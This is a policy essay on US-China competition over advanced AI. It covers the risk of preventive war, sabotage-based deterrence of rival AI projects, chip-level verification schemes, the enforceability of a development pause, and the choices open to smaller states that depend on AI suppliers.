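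Deliberately starting a nuclear war to stop a rival's AI therefore looks irrational, however far behind a state expects to fall. The danger comes from leaders who think they can keep an attack small or that the other side can't retaliate.

The United States was in a similar position in 1953, when the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons but was building more. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Eisenhower never started one. This is only one case, but a useful one, because American leaders could see their advantage shrinking and still chose to live with it.

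### When nobody knows how far ahead the leader is

States rarely know D, and it is especially hard to estimate for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Governments can therefore look at the same technology and disagree about who is stronger.

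A small change in Sarre's beliefs can change its decision, even if Norland's models stay the same. Suppose Sarre thinks there is a 10% chance that Norland's unreleased models will cut Sarre's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and that otherwise they will make no difference. The expected fall is 4 points, below the threshold of 6.7, so Sarre waits. If Sarre's intelligence agency raises the 10% to 20%, the expected fall is 8 points, and Sarre prefers war.

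Norland can't easily reassure Sarre, because it would deny having a breakthrough whether or not it had one. Proving what it can do could also help Sarre counter it. Fearon describes a similar problem before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at about 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Revealing its plan might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but could also have helped Russia prepare. Similarly, a state that demonstrates an AI-designed cyberattack shows its rival what to repair.

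AI companies can make the problem worse by exaggerating their lead to investors, because foreign governments also hear the claim that nobody will be able to catch up.

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk that states would attack before a rival developed it. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about safety but also less likely to start a war over it. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through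 an intelligence explosion.

Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another concern. China and the United States could already end up fighting over the island, and a race for AI would add to that danger.

War is one of three risks in their paper, and another is that the United States races and loses. The third, which they consider the worst, is that racing leaves too little time for safety work and both countries lose control of their AI. They think China doesn't yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence but might start if it believed that the United States was. Poor information makes the commitment problem worse here, since the United States can't prove that it would use a lead gently and China can't prove that it isn't racing.

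### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states should deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to achieving it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already more or less in this position.

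A state would escalate in steps, first spying on rival projects, then secretly interfering with their training runs, then openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bombing them. If every state expected this, none would gain much by racing for dominance.

The proposal is attractive because a declining state that can delay its rival's AI has an alternative to war, and the rival has a reason to negotiate before it gets too far ahead. The threat can work even if carrying it out might fail, because a state that expects a one-in-three chance of losing a project worth billions may do something less provocative.

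Rival states would struggle to detect a dangerous AI project. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a model for customers. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before anyone outside the company did. If AI research speeds up, spies would have even less time to notice a breakthrough, and a state that waited for clear evidence might act too late. But acting on weak evidence might lead it to attack a project that was no threat.

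Sabotage may also achieve little. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme. A company that keeps backups of its model might lose only the work done since the last backup. If the leader is seven months ahead and an attack sets it back two months, it is still five months ahead. The follower would have to keep attacking while the leader improved its defences.

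Bombing data centres would cause a longer delay, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and any attack that delays a rival enough to matter may start a war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against the proposal in their 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Nuclear deterrence also depends on a clear line, since everybody can tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off. No event in AI development is as obvious. If China saw a training run as a bid for dominance and the United States saw it as an ordinary product, China's threat of sabotage would not deter the run, and China would have to decide whether to act on the threat. Sabotage therefore seems more useful for gaining time than for creating lasting stability.

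### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

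Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

A channel for incidents could help clear up misunderstandings. If a cyberattack by a criminal group looked like Chinese sabotage, for example, American officials could ask before they responded. The channel does nothing about the commitment problem, because a government can drop an unwritten promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Even a written promise to keep humans involved would be hard to check, since the software in a drone can change overnight.

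Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. European powers did this in earlier centuries, when a state that gained territory might let its rivals gain some too. A state with a lead in AI could share its models or sell chips to its rival.

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore how AI chips could make promises easier to keep. Each chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been used for, or block uses that an agreement ruled out. If the two sides didn't trust each other's engineers, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would stop working whenever the two processors disagreed.

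Under one proposal, each side could shut off much of the other's AI computing power by withholding licences that the chips need to run. Aarne and Petrie compare this to sabotage without the explosions. The veto would give the trailing state something to bargain with, and neither side would expect to use it often.

A leader and a follower could agree on guarantees that keep the two sides roughly level, or on narrower ones that only protect each state's security, such as a promise not to develop technology that would undermine the other's nuclear deterrent. A leader would prefer the narrower kind because it could then keep most of its lead. The follower has good reason to refuse, since by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon, the follower may be too weak to object. It should therefore ask for the broader guarantee early, while it still has some leverage.

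These ideas are speculative, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. The secure chips would take years to design, and the two sides would still have to deal with the ordinary chips they already own. Inspectors would also miss some cheating. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

Gan argues that an agreement between the United States and China to stop developing more capable models, even one that inspectors could check, would weaken over time if both countries kept building data centres. A country that decided to cheat would have more computing power to cheat with.

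In his example, the follower starts six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes research on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs less than six months. The leader then has less time to notice and restart its own research, so inspectors have to detect violations sooner.

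Inspections can deter cheating even if they might miss it. In Gan's game, a country gets 2.5 points if both sides keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and succeeds, and 1 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is on average no better than keeping the agreement. But inspectors have to reach that chance of detection before the follower catches up.

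| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average time to detect cheating that is just short enough to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Inspections that detect cheating faster cost more. On Gan's numbers, each country will pay for inspections that take 18 months on average to detect cheating, but not for faster ones. The agreement can therefore last about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, it can last almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't start at all. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

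A smaller gap makes a pause harder to enforce. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original cost of inspections. Enforcement is easier when one side is well ahead, but the other side then has the most to fear from the leader's future strength.

Limits on computing power would address the cause directly, because a country that cheated would gain nothing by waiting if neither side could add chips during the pause. Aarne and Petrie think governments could enforce such a limit by tracking chips from the factory onwards, without special hardware. Researchers might still find ways to do more with the chips they had.

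Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and he says no evidence guides some of them, so the 19 months are not a forecast. He also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious loss. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes work when the pause is due to end and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If a short lead is worth little, as it would be for weapons that take five years to build, the temptation to cheat is smaller and an agreement could last longer.

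States can cooperate in some ways without inspectors. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Gan's example, an agreement can last about 25 months instead of 19 if it commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, because this commitment makes cooperation more valuable to both.

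### States outside the two leaders

For most countries, the immediate question is whom to depend on. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that the United States and China are competing to be first, while other countries are competing for better terms from their suppliers, which Späth calls "managed dependency".

Building everything AI needs at home is unrealistic. China refines most of the world's rare earths. One Dutch company makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. American companies own most of the large data centres. By some estimates, fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build frontier models. A country can bargain where it has several suppliers, as with cloud computing, but not where there is only one.

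This gives the suppliers power over their customers. A government can refuse to license chips, and the American rule of November 2026 already restricts what data centres in third countries can rent to Chinese companies. Companies have similar power. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Companies can do this quickly, as SpaceX did in Ukraine when it blocked Russian users from Starlink.

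*Alignment* with one of the leading countries is the quickest way to get good AI. The United Arab Emirates has agreed to host an American-backed campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirates gets advanced chips and investment, but Washington could cut off further supplies if relations worsened.

*Pooling* would let smaller countries share the cost. On the May 2025 figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10% of the world's AI computing power, which is about two thirds as much as China has. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power than American ones, so a pool of that size might be enough to follow the frontier.

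The practical obstacles are large. American companies own or rent part of that 10%. The European Union, which has about half of that share, has set aside €20 billion for large AI data centres but has repeatedly delayed them. Many researchers trained in Europe also leave for higher salaries in the United States. A wider group would also have to agree on where to build the data centres, who could use them first, and what to do if one member wanted the models for its army.

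*Open-weight models* are the cheapest option, and nobody can take them back once a country has downloaded them. Späth reports that they have been matching the best closed models within three to six months, and considers them good enough for most of what governments want, including logistics and battlefield targeting.

That independence has limits. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that uses them relies on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones. It also needs hardware, and a ministry that runs Kimi K3 on American chips depends on both China and the United States. Späth warns that the supply of good open models could dry up if American companies found a reliable way to prevent distillation.

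### Two blocs or wider diffusion

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and governments can control who buys them, which pushes other countries towards one leader or the other. But models are easy to copy, which lets countries on both sides use much the same AI.

Which effect is stronger may depend on how much computing power the most useful AI needs. If a model that runs on a few cheap machines can do most of what an army or a hospital wants, dozens of countries will have it. If the best results come from running thousands of copies of a very large model, countries will need access to huge data centres, most of which belong to the two leaders. Späth expects the cost of running models to rise as they become more capable, which would favour blocs.

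Ordinary AI could spread almost everywhere while the most powerful systems stayed with the United States, China and the partners they trusted. Other countries would then handle translation and paperwork about as well as everyone else, but would be worse at finding software flaws or designing weapons.

Other countries' choices will also affect the gap between the leaders. If Forethought is right that large trading blocs grow faster once AI can do most work, the side that attracts more partners gains markets, electricity and factories. The United States has a head start, but pressuring partners could drive them away. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. A country that has seen its neighbour lose access to American chips has good reason to keep a Chinese model on its own computers,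 even one that is six months out of date.
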